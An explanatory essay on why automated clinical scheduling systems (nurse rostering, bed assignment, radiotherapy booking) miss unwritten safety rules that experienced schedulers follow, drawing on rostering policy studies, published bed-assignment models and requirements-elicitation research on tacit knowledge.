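# How Tacit Safety Constraints Get Left Out of Objectives for Automated Clinical Scheduling

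## What is a clinical scheduling system told to do?

Clinical scheduling means deciding which staff work when, which patient gets which bed, and when each patient comes in for an appointment. Many hospitals still do all of this by hand. Where they use software, it searches for a schedule that follows a set of written rules and scores well on a written measure. The software's builders get the rules and the measure from the ward managers, bed managers and booking staff who do the scheduling. Those people know more about keeping a schedule safe than they tell the builders, so the software can produce a schedule that scores perfectly but that no experienced ward manager would use.

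### The three tasks

A roster assigns named staff to shifts over a period, usually four weeks or a month. On a hospital ward, the head nurse or ward manager normally draws it up. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that ward managers still often do this manually, with some help from planning tools, four to ten weeks ahead. The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan has about 760 nurses in 19 wards, each with its own roster. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes head nurses making those rosters by hand with great effort. *You have to get wet to learn how to swim* (Petrovic, 2017) points out that the makers of paper rosters worked from undocumented rules, so nobody else could check whether the rosters followed those rules.

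Bed assignment means choosing a ward, room and bed for each patient. *Decision support for hospital bed management* (Schmidt, Geisler and Spreckelsen, 2013) starts from five interviews at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. The hospital's planners kept lists of up to 100 patients and sorted them into three groups: admit within 24 hours, admit within a week, or admit later, generally within two months. They also had to follow limits on who could share a room, such as keeping men and women apart. The hospital's computer system let them look up and book beds but did not directly help them choose.

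Booking appointments can be the simplest of the three tasks or one of the hardest. Radiotherapy is hard to schedule because a patient may need 25 treatments on successive weekdays, and some patients need two a day at least six hours apart. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced administrators and therapists still do most of this booking by hand.

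### One small roster, in words and in symbols

An invented ward has four nurses, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and a roster that covers only Friday and Saturday. Each day needs one nurse on the day shift and two on the night shift. Nobody may work both shifts on the same day. Nobody who works Friday night may work the Saturday day shift, since that would leave no time to sleep. Ana badly wants Friday off, and Ben would also like it off. Three of the four nurses have to work on Friday, so Ana and Ben can't both have it off.

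To put this to a computer, let x(n, d, s) equal 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d, and 0 if not. These are the decision variables, the things the software is free to choose. Here there are sixteen. A ward of 30 nurses with eight kinds of shift over 28 days, which is about the size of problem Yamanashi has, needs 6,720. Let u(d, s) be the number of nurses missing from a shift. Then the whole problem is:

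- x(n, d, day) + x(n, d, night) ≤ 1, for every nurse n and each day d
- x(n, Fri, night) + x(n, Sat, day) ≤ 1, for every nurse n
- u(d, day) ≥ 1 − Σ x(n, d, day) and u(d, night) ≥ 2 − Σ x(n, d, night), adding over all nurses, with u never below 0
- minimise Z = 3 × [x(Ana, Fri, day) + x(Ana, Fri, night)] + 1 × [x(Ben, Fri, day) + x(Ben, Fri, night)] + 100 × Σ u(d, s)

The top two lines are hard constraints, meaning the software rejects any roster that breaks one. Z is the objective, the quantity the software minimizes (other systems maximize one). Full staffing and the two requests are soft constraints. The software may break them, but each one it breaks adds a penalty weight to Z, which is 100 for full staffing, 3 for Ana's request and 1 for Ben's. The best roster gives Ana Friday off and makes Ben work, for a Z of 1. Giving Ben the day off instead results in a Z of 3. Giving it to both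 leaves a shift one nurse short and results in a Z of 100.

Those weights are modelled on a published nurse-rostering problem. *ASTOR* (2026), a test of how well programs turn worded problems into mathematics, reuses that problem with requests weighted at 1, 2 or 3, each missing nurse at 100 and each surplus nurse at 1. Somebody chose these values, and as *ASTOR* notes, other numbers would produce the same order of preference.

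Real systems have longer lists of constraints and some refinements. The Yamanashi model has ten hard constraints and nine soft ones, and several of these are strict and mild versions of the same rule. For many of the soft constraints, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so being two nurses short on one night adds a penalty of 4, while being one short on each of two nights adds a total of 2. The model also ranks its soft constraints, and the solver reduces the penalties in the top rank as far as it can before moving to the next. It never accepts a larger penalty in a higher rank to reduce one in a lower rank.

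The choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote an objective for radiotherapy scheduling as a weighted sum of eight penalties, including penalties for idle gaps on a machine, overtime, and moving a patient between machines. They ran one solver on the same simulated patients with two sets of weights, and both schedules met the same hard constraints. The share of treatments that fell inside each patient's preferred one-hour window was 90.0% when the weights favoured steady treatment times and 45.2% when they favoured finishing early.

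### What goes in, and who signs off

Rule-based solvers are the oldest kind of system still in wide use. A solver takes a list of constraints and facts and searches for the best schedule that satisfies the constraints. The hospital at Yamanashi is trying one in six wards. The facts it uses there include each nurse's skill level and group (senior, intermediate, novice), the shifts worked last month, and everyone's requests. The head nurse watches the roster appear in a web browser, changes shifts by hand, locks the ones that must not move, and runs the solver again on the rest. A human approves the whole roster before anyone works it.

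That editing can be extensive. Petrovic reports, on anecdotal evidence from 2017, that automatic rostering software fills on average only 60–65% of shifts without breaking a rule, and that people fill the rest. Smet's doctoral thesis, *Nurse rostering* (2015), whose methods went into commercial rostering software, also describes staff changing the finished roster to correct faults they see and add requirements the software was never given.

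Other systems feed machine-learned forecasts to a solver. A prototype by Rollwagen and colleagues predicts, for the next 30 days, how much care a ward's patients will need and how many staff will be off sick. A simple search procedure then proposes single changes to an existing roster, such as giving a nurse the day off from a shift that looks overstaffed. The planner accepts or declines each one.

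Forecasts can also drive decisions across several hospitals. *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models lending nurses among the 16 hospitals of Indiana University Health. A manager sets tentative transfers two weeks ahead and revises them each morning. The objective adds up premium pay, travel bonuses, cancellation fees and the cost of shortages. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) uses each emergency patient's predicted chance of admission to request ward beds early. This has so far been done only in simulation.

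A forecast changes the numbers inside the constraints. For example, it can raise the number of nurses needed on Saturday night from two to three. It adds no rule about which three nurses to assign, so a system that uses forecasts chooses them using only the rules its builders put in, just as a solver without forecasts does.

The newest systems are agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and they are given their rules as ordinary text. In the radiotherapy study, the researchers gave ChatGPT a standing set of written rules, the current treatment calendar and the day's new patients, and it wrote a schedule without using a solver. Some early drafts kept the six-hour gap between two treatments on the same day but put the second so late that it ran past closing time, so the researchers had to add an instruction to prevent this. A separate program checked every schedule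 against the hard constraints. Zhang and colleagues want human review and local approval to follow that check in any clinical use.

Scheduling agents that talk to patients leave less room for staff to review bookings. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a research system that books, changes and cancels appointments through a fixed set of software tools, with hand-written guardrails around the model. It completed 91.8% of its tasks and complied with the safety rules in 96.0% of the tests designed to probe them, but those were rules somebody had already stated. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's commercial Connect Health service can now handle routine calls on its own, including bookings, even outside office hours. Some patients will probably have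 a confirmed appointment before anyone at the clinic has looked at it.

### When a rule counts as tacit

A tacit safety constraint, or "unstated rule" for short, is a rule that protects patients or staff and that experienced schedulers follow, but that nobody has stated to the system's builders. Laws, contracts and hospital policies count as stated if any builder would be expected to work from them.

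Legal rest periods fail the last condition because they are in writing, although they do protect people and schedulers follow them. In one Belgian hospital that Smet studied, every employee was due 35 hours of rest a week, and the rostering software included that rule. Leaving out such a rule would be a bad mistake by the builder, but anyone with a copy of the law could catch it.

A nurse's wish to have Fridays off is not a tacit safety constraint. The head nurse may know about it without having written it down, but ignoring it would only annoy the nurse. It is still a preference if the software makes it a hard constraint, because "hard" describes how the software handles a rule, not the rule's purpose. Yamanashi, for example, treats shift requests mostly as hard constraints, ahead of many rules that have more to do with safety. If the head nurse instead keeps someone off Fridays because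 they come straight from a night job elsewhere and are too tired to work safely, that is a safety rule, and it is tacit if only the head nurse knows it.

The rule that a night shift must never consist only of newly qualified nurses protects both the nurses and their patients, who may deteriorate at three in the morning when nobody on the ward has seen that happen before. Whether the rule is tacit depends on the hospital. The model in Smet's thesis accepts rules of this kind, and gives as an example at least one senior caregiver for every five juniors. Yamanashi's model can require a minimum number of nurses from the senior group on each shift. Petrovic lists the ratio between levels of experience as a standard part of a roster model. The rule is an ordinary stated constraint if someone has entered it, and tacit if nobody has or the software has no place for it. The four lines of the invented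 roster above would allow such a night, because they count nurses without recording when each one qualified.

Whether a rule is tacit therefore depends on both the rule and the particular system, so it is hard to say in general how many tacit rules there are. The Yamanashi team did find, though, that head nurses often expressed their implicit knowledge only once they had a generated roster to criticise.

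### Four ways to get the same bad night

If a roster puts only newly qualified nurses on a Saturday night, there are four possible explanations. One is that nobody told the software to avoid this. The examples here are all invented and concern the same rule.

- Omitted: the head nurse never mentions the rule, and the software has no line for it.
- Misbuilt: the head nurse asks for one senior to every five juniors, and the programmer rounds down, so a night with four juniors needs no senior at all.
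- Underweighted: the rule carries a penalty of 2, and the software breaks it to grant a day-off request worth 3.
- Overruled: the software flags the night as unsafe, and the manager publishes the roster anyway because both senior nurses are ill.

Only the omitted rule is a tacit safety constraint. Each problem needs a different remedy. Someone has to get the head nurse to state an omitted rule, a programmer has to fix a misbuilt one, and an underweighted one needs a larger weight. More staff might help with an overruled rule, but better software won't help.

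It is easy to underweight a constraint by accident. In a hospital reception ward with 100 soft constraints, Smet compared the weights the head nurse had entered into the software with the priorities implied by three years of rosters the same person had made by hand. The two differed widely. Smet acknowledges that this comparison treats a rule as unimportant if past rosters often broke it, when the rule may just have been hard to keep. Still, rosters generated with the entered weights broke rules in a different pattern from the handmade ones, so the weights were evidently a poor record of the head nurse's priorities.

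The Yamanashi system also allows a technical form of overruling, because when no roster satisfies every hard constraint, it can relax them and apply a penalty that outranks all the ordinary penalties for breaking soft constraints. Of 50 test problems built to resemble the hospital's own, 60% had no solution until the solver relaxed a hard constraint. A head nurse who approves such a roster has decided to overrule a rule only if they noticed that the solver relaxed it.

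The four cases look identical on the ward because the same people are assigned to the same Saturday night. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs the list of rules the builders received, the code, the weights, and an account of what the manager knew when the roster was posted.

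## Which safety rules do schedulers follow without writing them down?

Ward managers often follow rules that the builder of a scheduling system won't find in any document. In *The nurse rostering problem*, Drake (2014) examined rosters from 28 wards in 14 hospitals over four years. Drake interviewed senior nurses about staffing levels and ward managers about the rules behind their rosters, then used HealthRoster, a commercial rostering program, to count unfilled shifts and broken rules in the rosters. The managers' rules were often "undocumented, tacit and informal". Drake also found that rostering could be highly political, so some of these rules may have had little to do with safety.

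*Evaluation of the Implementation Process of E-rostering System in Letterkenny University Hospital*, a paper about a hospital in Ireland, summarizes a study of 14 hospitals, which it places in Malaysia. Only two used a written rostering policy, and both policies were several years old. The summary lists ten rules common on the wards. Most are limits a program can easily check, such as a nurse's maximum weekly hours, and two concern having the right grade and skills for the duty. The last is "keep staff apart". A program can enforce that too once somebody enters two names, but the ward manager may be the only person who knows which two people to separate and why.

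One would most expect to find unwritten rules in hospitals without a written policy. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is a harder test of whether schedulers follow such rules, because many of its trusts, the organizations that run its hospitals, publish their rostering policies.

### What hospitals put in writing

Drake (2017), in *e-Roster Policy*, analyzed 46 e-rostering policies and compared them with a manual from New South Wales, Australia. The abstract gives the number as 27, but the study itself lists 46. Any hospital that adopts rostering software has to write down its rules in some form, so these policies show what managers wrote when they had to.

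Most of the 46 policies set out how many requests a nurse may make, who approves the roster and when it must be published. All had fairness as an objective, and 35 tied it to safe staffing. But none defined either term for rostering, although 23 had a section of definitions.

The rules for building the roster itself were patchier. These are the ones in Drake's count that have most to do with safety:

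| Rule | Policies, out of 46 | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute break in shifts over six hours | 36 | |
| Who is in charge of the shift | 30 | |
| Limit on consecutive days worked | 28 | Maximum of 7 to 10 days |
| Rest days | 24 | |
| Students work alongside their mentor | 18 | |
| Limit on consecutive nights | 15 | Mostly 4 nights |
| Senior staff work different shifts from each other | 14 | |
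| Limit on consecutive long days | 12 | 2 to 4 days |
| No early shift right after a late one | 9 | |
| Minimum days off after nights | 5 | |

No rule appeared in all 46 policies. Some of the agreement between trusts may not have been independent, because twelve of the policies shared at least half their text with others in the sample.

A rule missing from a trust's policy may still be written down elsewhere. Forty of the policies refer to separate local policies for each ward, and staffing levels and skill mix are among the main topics they leave to the wards. Some wards probably have a good document, or have entered the rule in the software. The New South Wales manual contains no specific rostering constraints and gives managers room to develop their own. A builder who works only from the central policy will therefore miss most of what a ward does about skill mix, whether or not the ward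 has written it down.

The policies also have no procedure for deciding who moves between wards during a shortage, though twelve of them contain the same statement that staff may have to work in other clinical areas. Somebody decides on the day, and presumably knows, for example, which nurses can manage on the heart ward.

National guidance has since become more specific. The policy checklist in NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Nursing and midwifery e-rostering* (2019) covers rest between shifts, such as 11 hours, and skill mix, with examples of skills each shift might need: taking charge, giving intravenous drugs, and restraining a patient. But the checklist's yes-or-no questions are only about whether the policy covers a topic. The matching audit form for ward managers includes the question "Is the skill mix maintained?" but no standard for judging the answer. A trust could answer yes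 to every question even if the rule against staffing nights only with newly qualified nurses was unwritten and known only to the ward manager.

### What the bed models left out

The best record of which bed-assignment rules people write down is the series of mathematical models that researchers have published. Many build on *A hybrid tabu search algorithm for automatically assigning patients to beds* (Demeester, Souffriau and colleagues, 2010), whose model has eight hard constraints. Four are basic bookkeeping, such as never giving one bed to two patients. The other four keep men and women in separate rooms, keep patients out of departments unsuited to their age, provide the equipment a treatment requires, and give a single room to anyone who needs quarantine. Five soft constraints cover the patient's choice of room, the right department, the right kind of room for the illness, equipment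 that is recommended but not essential, and avoiding unplanned moves.

The program searches by making small changes to a complete plan, and during the search it treats those last four hard constraints as penalties. The penalty is 10 for breaking quarantine, 5 for putting a man in a women's room, and 11 for an unplanned move. If each counts once, leaving an infectious patient in a shared room adds a smaller penalty than making an unplanned move. Demeester and colleagues offer the weights as an example and leave the balance to each hospital's management, but a hospital that copied them would give the quarantine rule too little weight.

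They also assume that management has settled all the admission rules in advance. They did interview experienced admission schedulers, and used what they learned to make their invented test data realistic. Their review of earlier research includes the remark that admissions should ideally take the nurses' workload into account, but their own model doesn't do this, so the objective omits a rule that appears in the same article.

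Nurses' workload stayed out of the models for years. Schäfer, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem*, compare twelve earlier models by other researchers, and all twelve consider only the patients' side. Their own model has terms for patients, doctors and nurses. In words, and with the weights they used, the software maximizes:

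- U = 1 × (value of the beds given to patients) − 0.1 × (age gaps between roommates, in years) + 2 × (rooms with patients from only one department) − 2 × (care needed beyond what each ward can provide)

The first two terms are for patients, the third is for doctors, who walk less if their patients are together, and the fourth is for nurses. The last three terms are summed over every day in the plan. Each patient needs a certain number of "care units", and each ward's staffing limits how many it can provide.

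The later model adds emergency patients, who arrive without notice, to the 2010 model, and the software holds beds for expected emergency patients. When the wards are full, patients can wait in an overflow area such as a hallway, and their priority rises the longer they wait. The later model also adds age gaps, departments and care units. It forbids moving a settled patient for non-medical reasons, which the 2010 model only penalized, and it no longer scores whether patients get the type of room they asked for.

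The team learned much of this from interviews with nurses, doctors and managers at the large German hospital where it was working, according to Walther, whose doctoral thesis contains the earlier version of the model. For example, the team added age gaps to the objective because nurses and doctors there said that patients of similar age get along better. The interviews evidently brought out things that nobody had put into a model before.

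They didn't sort those things by importance, though. With these weights, one care unit too many on a ward for a day adds a penalty of 2, the same as a 20-year age gap between roommates for a day. The software would overload a ward's nurses by one care unit to avoid a 21-year gap. Schäfer and colleagues say they set the weights in line with those the hospital was using. This trade-off may be harmless if a care unit is a small amount of work. But the software now weighs a rule about how many patients the nurses can look after against rules about pleasant company and shorter walks, without giving it priority.

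### What the rules protect

Written policies cover some aspects of skill mix, including who is in charge, where students work and whether senior staff are spread across shifts. But some written rules work against a good mix. Twenty of the 46 policies in Drake's 2017 study put senior sisters and charge nurses, who are among the most experienced people on a ward, on standard weekday shifts, so other people have to supply the experience at night and on weekends. A schedule can also meet the requirement that somebody be in charge by assigning a nurse who has never run a shift to lead three beginners. Ward managers avoid this because they follow an unwritten rule about the whole group on the shift.

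Rules about fatigue are the easiest to write because they mostly count one person's hours. Gaps tend to appear where two limits interact. Suppose a policy allows four nights in a row and requires 11 hours between shifts but, like most policies in the sample, sets no minimum number of days off after nights. A nurse could finish a fourth night on Friday morning and start a day shift on Saturday morning without breaking either limit. A scheduler who has worked that pattern would probably avoid assigning it.

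Both bed models handle infection by respecting isolation, which works once a doctor has ordered it. A bed manager may act sooner, for instance by keeping a patient with unexplained diarrhea out of a four-bed room before the test results are back. Other infection rules depend on data split between two systems. For example, an experienced charge nurse wouldn't assign the same nurse to a patient in isolation and a patient with a very weak immune system. The bed software has no record of who is on duty, and the rostering software has no record of who is in the beds, so neither can represent this rule.

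Rules about observing patients are the least written down. Demeester and colleagues let a treatment require a room with telemetry, equipment that sends a patient's readings to staff elsewhere, but neither bed model has a rule about which patients the nurses can see. A bed manager might put a confused patient who keeps climbing out of bed opposite the nurses' station, and give the quiet room at the end of the corridor to someone who can use a call bell. Both models treat those two rooms as identical if they have the same beds and equipment and belong to the same department. A modeller could easily add "visible from the station" as a property of a room, but would first have to think of it.

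The bed models represent continuity of care as a limit on patient moves. None of the staffing policy rules Drake counted is about assigning the same nurse to the same patients again. Walther notes that nurses work in practiced teams on particular wards and can't easily transfer, but the British policies let managers send them elsewhere in a shortage. A program that counts nurses hospital-wide would accept a shift filled by five capable people who had never worked on that ward.

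Rules about keeping particular people apart are the hardest to find in writing. Some apply to staff, like the Malaysian rule, and others to patients. Planners in Aachen told Schmidt and colleagues in interviews that they preferred, allowed or excluded certain combinations of patients in the same room for medical, insurance or social reasons. The model based on those interviews assigns patients to groups of similar beds and leaves the choice of bed for later, so it can't keep two particular patients out of the same room, even if a planner says they must be apart. Some of these rules exist for reasons that don't belong in a scheduling system, such as a harassment complaint or a violent former partner.

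Across these groups, the written rules mostly concern one nurse's hours or one patient's needs, while the unwritten ones more often concern who is scheduled with whom. There are exceptions, such as written policies that spread senior staff across shifts, but the pattern gives someone building an automated scheduler some idea where to look for missing rules. A longer policy of the usual kind probably wouldn't help much, because it would add more limits on individuals.

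These studies didn't measure how much harm results from breaking any one of these rules. Drake counted broken rules and unfilled shifts. Schäfer and colleagues scored bed plans by their own objective, and improved the score by up to 3.3% on real hospital data. That score combines how far doctors walk with how overloaded nurses are, so it could improve while a ward became less safe.

Many observational studies have linked low nurse staffing to higher death rates in hospitals. This is good evidence for minimum staffing numbers, but weaker evidence for a rule about which nurses should work together. To test a rule against all-novice nights, a researcher could compare nights with and without an experienced nurse on the same ward, adjusting for how ill the patients were. Even this comparison could mislead, because a good ward manager puts experienced nurses on the nights they expect to be hardest,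 and those nights might have more deaths despite the better staffing. Without a careful comparison, the case for a rule depends on a ward manager's account of what goes wrong when it's broken. That account is often persuasive, but ward managers can be wrong, and some have other reasons for wanting a rule.

### Habit, favors and ward politics

Not everything a ward manager does reflects hidden wisdom. In a 2014 study, Drake described "information anarchy" and "information feudalism" on the wards, terms from management research for workplaces where everyone keeps their own information or where local bosses control it. According to the Letterkenny summary, ward managers under similar pressure solved the same problem in different ways and seemed to apply or ignore rules arbitrarily. Drake later repeated that finding and added that it affected "certain individuals or groups of staff", which sounds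 like favoritism.

Interviews bring out rules that protect the hospital's business as well as rules that protect patients. In the German bed model, a planned patient carries a weight of 10 and an emergency patient a weight of 9, so when beds are short the planned patient tends to get one first. Walther explains in the thesis that planned patients are less willing to wait in a hallway and may go to another hospital for treatment, which would hurt the first hospital's reputation. Walther maintains that both groups get the same care, but also says that staff typically can't offer the same level of medical assistance in overflow areas. The extra priority for patients who have already waited offsets some of the disadvantage, but emergency patients bear whatever risk the rule creates.

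One way to tell an unwritten safety rule from a privilege is to ask what would happen, and to whom, if the software broke it. For example, a ward might have two rules: Ana never works nights with Ben, and Cleo never works at Christmas. The ward manager might explain that Ben once humiliated Ana for asking a question, and that she now won't call him when a patient gets worse, so breaking the first rule would endanger patients. If the reason for the second rule is that Cleo has worked there longest, it's a privilege, perhaps a fair one, that doesn't make patients safer.

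Changing the names also helps. The rule about Ana and Ben would apply to any two nurses if one was afraid to ask the other for help. If the Christmas rule would disappear under a different ward manager, it is probably the manager's own rule rather than the ward's. A second ward manager, or the nurses who lose out under the rule, can check the explanation, which they have less reason to defend.

Past rosters are weak evidence of which rules matter because, as Smet acknowledged, a manager may have broken a rule because it was hard to keep, not because it was unimportant. The software's records don't resolve this, since Drake found that it separates hard rules from those that only produce a warning but doesn't otherwise distinguish rules by importance. *The 'Robust' roster* reports that managers on some wards approve rosters regardless of how many rules the rosters break. The most informative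 cases are those in which the manager could have kept a rule without any drawback but broke it anyway.

NHS England and NHS Improvement's formal standard is that local rules that depart from national guidance should have supporting evidence and an auditable decision process. This would expose many rules that are really favors. Strict application would also eliminate real safety rules, because the accidents they prevent are rare and a single ward may never record enough of them to prove that the rules work. A rule based on a confidential complaint can't be fully open to audit either. Published research offers limited help, since *NHS managers' use of nursing workforce planning and deployment technologies* found that studies often lack detail on how managers apply their professional judgment to staffing decisions.

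Some unwritten rules both favor one member of staff and protect the ward from being short-staffed. The ward managers in Drake's 2014 study described staff who called in sick when their requests for time off were refused. A manager who always gives one nurse Saturdays off may be playing favorites, or may have learned that the nurse will otherwise call in sick, or both. If someone building an automated scheduler removes the rule as unfair, the ward could be left short on Saturday nights.

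When nobody can settle what a rule is for, it makes sense to record it with its reason and a review date, and to give it a modest penalty weight in the meantime. The NHS guide recommends something similar for individual working restrictions, which the ward, the personnel department and the employee should formally agree on and review at least once a year. Ten of the 46 policies in Drake's sample included a review of personal working patterns.

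## Why do experts leave out rules they find obvious?

If the ward manager never mentions a rule, nobody can record it or the reason for it. Software developers have met this problem in many trades. In requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system must do, an analyst usually interviews future users. Analysts don't always notice what they are missing. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, lists tacit knowledge among the difficulties of this work and reports that none of the earlier studies it discusses had identified that difficulty.

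### What the expert can't say, or doesn't think to say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He wanted to explain scientific work, much of which depends on know-how that people learn through practice and struggle to write down. On his view, a skilled person, such as a cyclist, follows rules without knowing them as rules.

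A ward manager may glance at the proposed staffing for a Saturday night and call it too weak. Asked why, the manager points to one nurse, but would accept the same nurse on another night with different colleagues. The manager is judging all five staff together, along with how ill the patients are, and can't explain the reasoning. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues report similar remarks from a bank manager who trusted gut decisions and a steelworker who could tell by looking which slab would be trouble to roll (in *Managing Requirements Knowledge*, edited by Maalej and Thurimella, 2013).

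There is some evidence of this from rostering. Weil, Heus and colleagues (1998), in *The Nurse Scheduling Problem*, describe Gymnaste, a rostering program developed over five years through user feedback on successive prototypes. They concluded that no formula could pick out the best roster. Head nurses couldn't rank the weights, their priorities could change over time, and some constraints were still implicit. The paper doesn't name those constraints, so it shows that rules stayed unstated through five years of contact with users, but not that anyone tried and failed to state them.

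Experts often leave out a rule they could easily state because they assume the listener knows it. Conversation depends on such assumptions. Gervasi and colleagues point out that a customer ordering tea doesn't ask for the water to be boiled. For the same reason, a ward manager who tells an analyst "I need two nurses on at night" may not mention that one of them should have worked nights before. Another ward manager would understand that, but the analyst records only that two nurses are needed.

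An expert may also leave out a fact because they think it is irrelevant. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes an art historian who wanted software to help work out who painted a picture. The historian knew that many of the photographs the software would need existed only on paper, but didn't mention this until the analyst asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff.

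That was one of 34 interviews by the same analyst, with 11 experts in various fields and seven software engineers playing the customer. Ferrari and colleagues collected remarks that had confused the analyst and examined what the analyst learned by following them up. Of the experts' remarks, 61% led to unspoken facts about the expert's field and 15% to unspoken wishes for the software. For the software engineers' remarks, the figures were 12% and 59%. The researchers classified the remarks themselves and warn against general conclusions. Still, ward managers would probably resemble the other experts and leave out facts about the ward more often than wishes for the software.

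Some rules come to mind only when a situation calls for them. Suppose a booking clerk never gives a late slot to a diabetic patient who must fast before a scan, because the patient's blood sugar could fall too low. The clerk may not think of this rule when asked to list the rules for booking scans, but would remember it on seeing a request form for such a patient. Gervasi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Maiden and Rugg, call knowledge that is hard to recall without a cue "semi-tacit". They also pass on a warning that people tend to remember memorable events better than common ones, so the clerk might describe a disaster from last winter and leave out routine weekly events.

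Experts also simplify their work when they describe it. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) interviewed ship surveyors at DNV, a company that certifies vessels, and watched surveyors work for over 80 hours. The surveyors simplified and generalized in interviews, but on the ships they kept changing the procedure to suit the circumstances.

Other rules have never come up, because no human would propose a schedule that breaks them. A roster could, for example, give Wednesday off to everyone who works Tuesday, so that nobody on duty on Wednesday has met any of the patients. Rosters made by hand rarely do this, since people's days off are naturally staggered. A ward manager may therefore never have had to reject such a roster, or to think of "keep somebody on from the day before" as a rule.

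This explanation rests more on reasoning than on evidence, because it's hard to count rules that nobody has needed yet. There is some suggestive evidence from interviews, in which requirements that neither side had thought of beforehand came up in 16% of the cases with software engineers and 8% of those with other experts. Ferrari and colleagues, who ran the study, attribute the difference to the engineers' ideas being more novel, since most were for new kinds of consumer product. A program that can propose any roster is similarly new to a ward, so it may also reveal the need for rules that nobody had thought of.

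### What the expert would rather not say

Suppose a nurse made a drug error last year, and the ward manager agreed to deal with it informally. Since then, the manager has never left that nurse in charge at night. If the manager entered this safety rule in the software, somebody might ask the reason for it, and the manager would have to explain why there was no incident report.

Giving the software a ward's true priorities can be just as awkward for a head nurse, because it would put breaches of employment law in writing. Weil and colleagues found that real rosters frequently broke that law, and that the constraints ranked highest on paper weren't reliably the ones that wards put first. They thought this might surprise hospitals' general managers.

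Experts can also lose power by stating their rules. Gervasi and colleagues review management research in which companies value tacit knowledge because competitors can't copy it. A ward manager has a similar reason to value it, because a central rostering office can't easily take over the job if only the manager knows who can safely work with whom. Drake's findings on ward politics and the history of Gymnaste are consistent with this. Early prototypes of Gymnaste could exchange nurses between teams, but the developers removed the feature after staff resisted it and unions opposed it.

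It isn't clear how often experts stay silent deliberately. Gervasi and colleagues list deliberate silence among the reasons for withholding knowledge, while Sporsem and colleagues think withholding is usually unintentional. That may be true of ship surveyors describing how they inspect a tank, but ward managers probably have more to hide because they decide who works at Christmas.

### Who knows what

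Gervasi and colleagues offer a way to keep these cases apart. They take a piece of knowledge k, a person s, a document d and a project p, and ask whether four things are true:

- accessible(s, k): s uses k in acting or deciding, knowingly or not
- expressible(s, k): s is able to put k into a recorded form
- articulated(s, d, k): s has actually put k into d
- relevant(p, k): p needs k to reach its goal

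Normally, anything a person has articulated is expressible, and anything expressible is accessible, but the reverse doesn't hold. The ward manager's feeling about a weak Saturday night is relevant and accessible but not expressible. The rule about having worked nights before is also expressible, but nobody has articulated it. Both are missing from the requirements document, so an analyst reading it can't tell the two cases apart.

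The framework also covers what the analyst knows. It borrows from Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, who spoke at a 2002 press briefing of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Gervasi and colleagues added the unknown known, which the customer holds and the analyst doesn't. Here is how some invented bed-assignment rules would fit, using the definitions that Ferrari and colleagues give for the four classes, with the unknown known split in two:

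| Class | Bed manager | Analyst | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Has stated it | Has understood it | Men and women don't share a room |
| Known unknown | Hasn't stated it | Knows there is something to ask | Who gets the last single room when two patients need it |
| Unknown known, expressible | Could state it but hasn't | Doesn't suspect it | A confused patient who climbs out of bed goes opposite the nurses' station |
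| Unknown known, not expressible | Acts on it but can't describe it | Doesn't suspect it | A new patient who looks likely to get worse overnight goes near the station |
| Unknown unknown | Doesn't know it | Doesn't know it | Two rooms share ventilation, so a patient with an airborne infection can't go in either if the other holds someone vulnerable |

The last rule isn't a tacit safety constraint, because bed managers don't know about it and so don't follow it. Only the hospital's engineers know about the ventilation, so interviews with bed managers won't reveal it. Ferrari and colleagues saw something similar when a customer and an analyst discussed the safety of a smart elevator at length and neither mentioned certification.

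Known unknowns can mislead too, because the analyst may wrongly assume that the expert has an answer. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to build software that would detect early signs of dementia from how people use a computer. At the start, the team believed they knew where to find the necessary knowledge and only had to get the details from clinical experts. But the experts had limited consensus, and the team came away with a partial model. Three bed managers asked about the last single room might likewise give three different answers.

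The boundaries between the classes aren't firm. In Sporsem and colleagues' version of the grid, a rule that people rely on without realizing it fits both the unknown known and the unknown unknown. The rule about keeping somebody on from the day before fits none of them, even though most rosters obey it. Gervasi and colleagues count knowledge as accessible only when there is proof that someone has used it. They set aside knowledge that a person could use but never has, which excludes the rules that no human scheduler has ever needed.

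A rule can also change class through a misunderstanding. A British bed manager might say that one ward shouldn't get all the "heavy" patients, meaning those who need a lot of nursing, and the analyst might add a limit in kilograms. Both would then think the rule is a known known. Ferrari and colleagues found that 7% of the confusing remarks from experts had at first gone unnoticed in this way, though they could count only those discovered later. In the hospital's software, this would be a misbuilt rule, not an omitted one, because the bed manager did state it.

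### When the builders cause the silence

Sometimes an expert is willing to explain a rule, but the project has no way to record it. Weil and colleagues observed that paper rosters carry remarks about late arrivals, special wishes and swaps. A database needs a field for each kind of fact. Suppose a hospital's staff records hold each nurse's grade and contracted hours, but not whether the nurse has ever handled a cardiac arrest without senior help. An analyst who starts from the records won't ask about that experience. A ward manager who mentions it will be told there is no field for it, and will probably stop mentioning such things.

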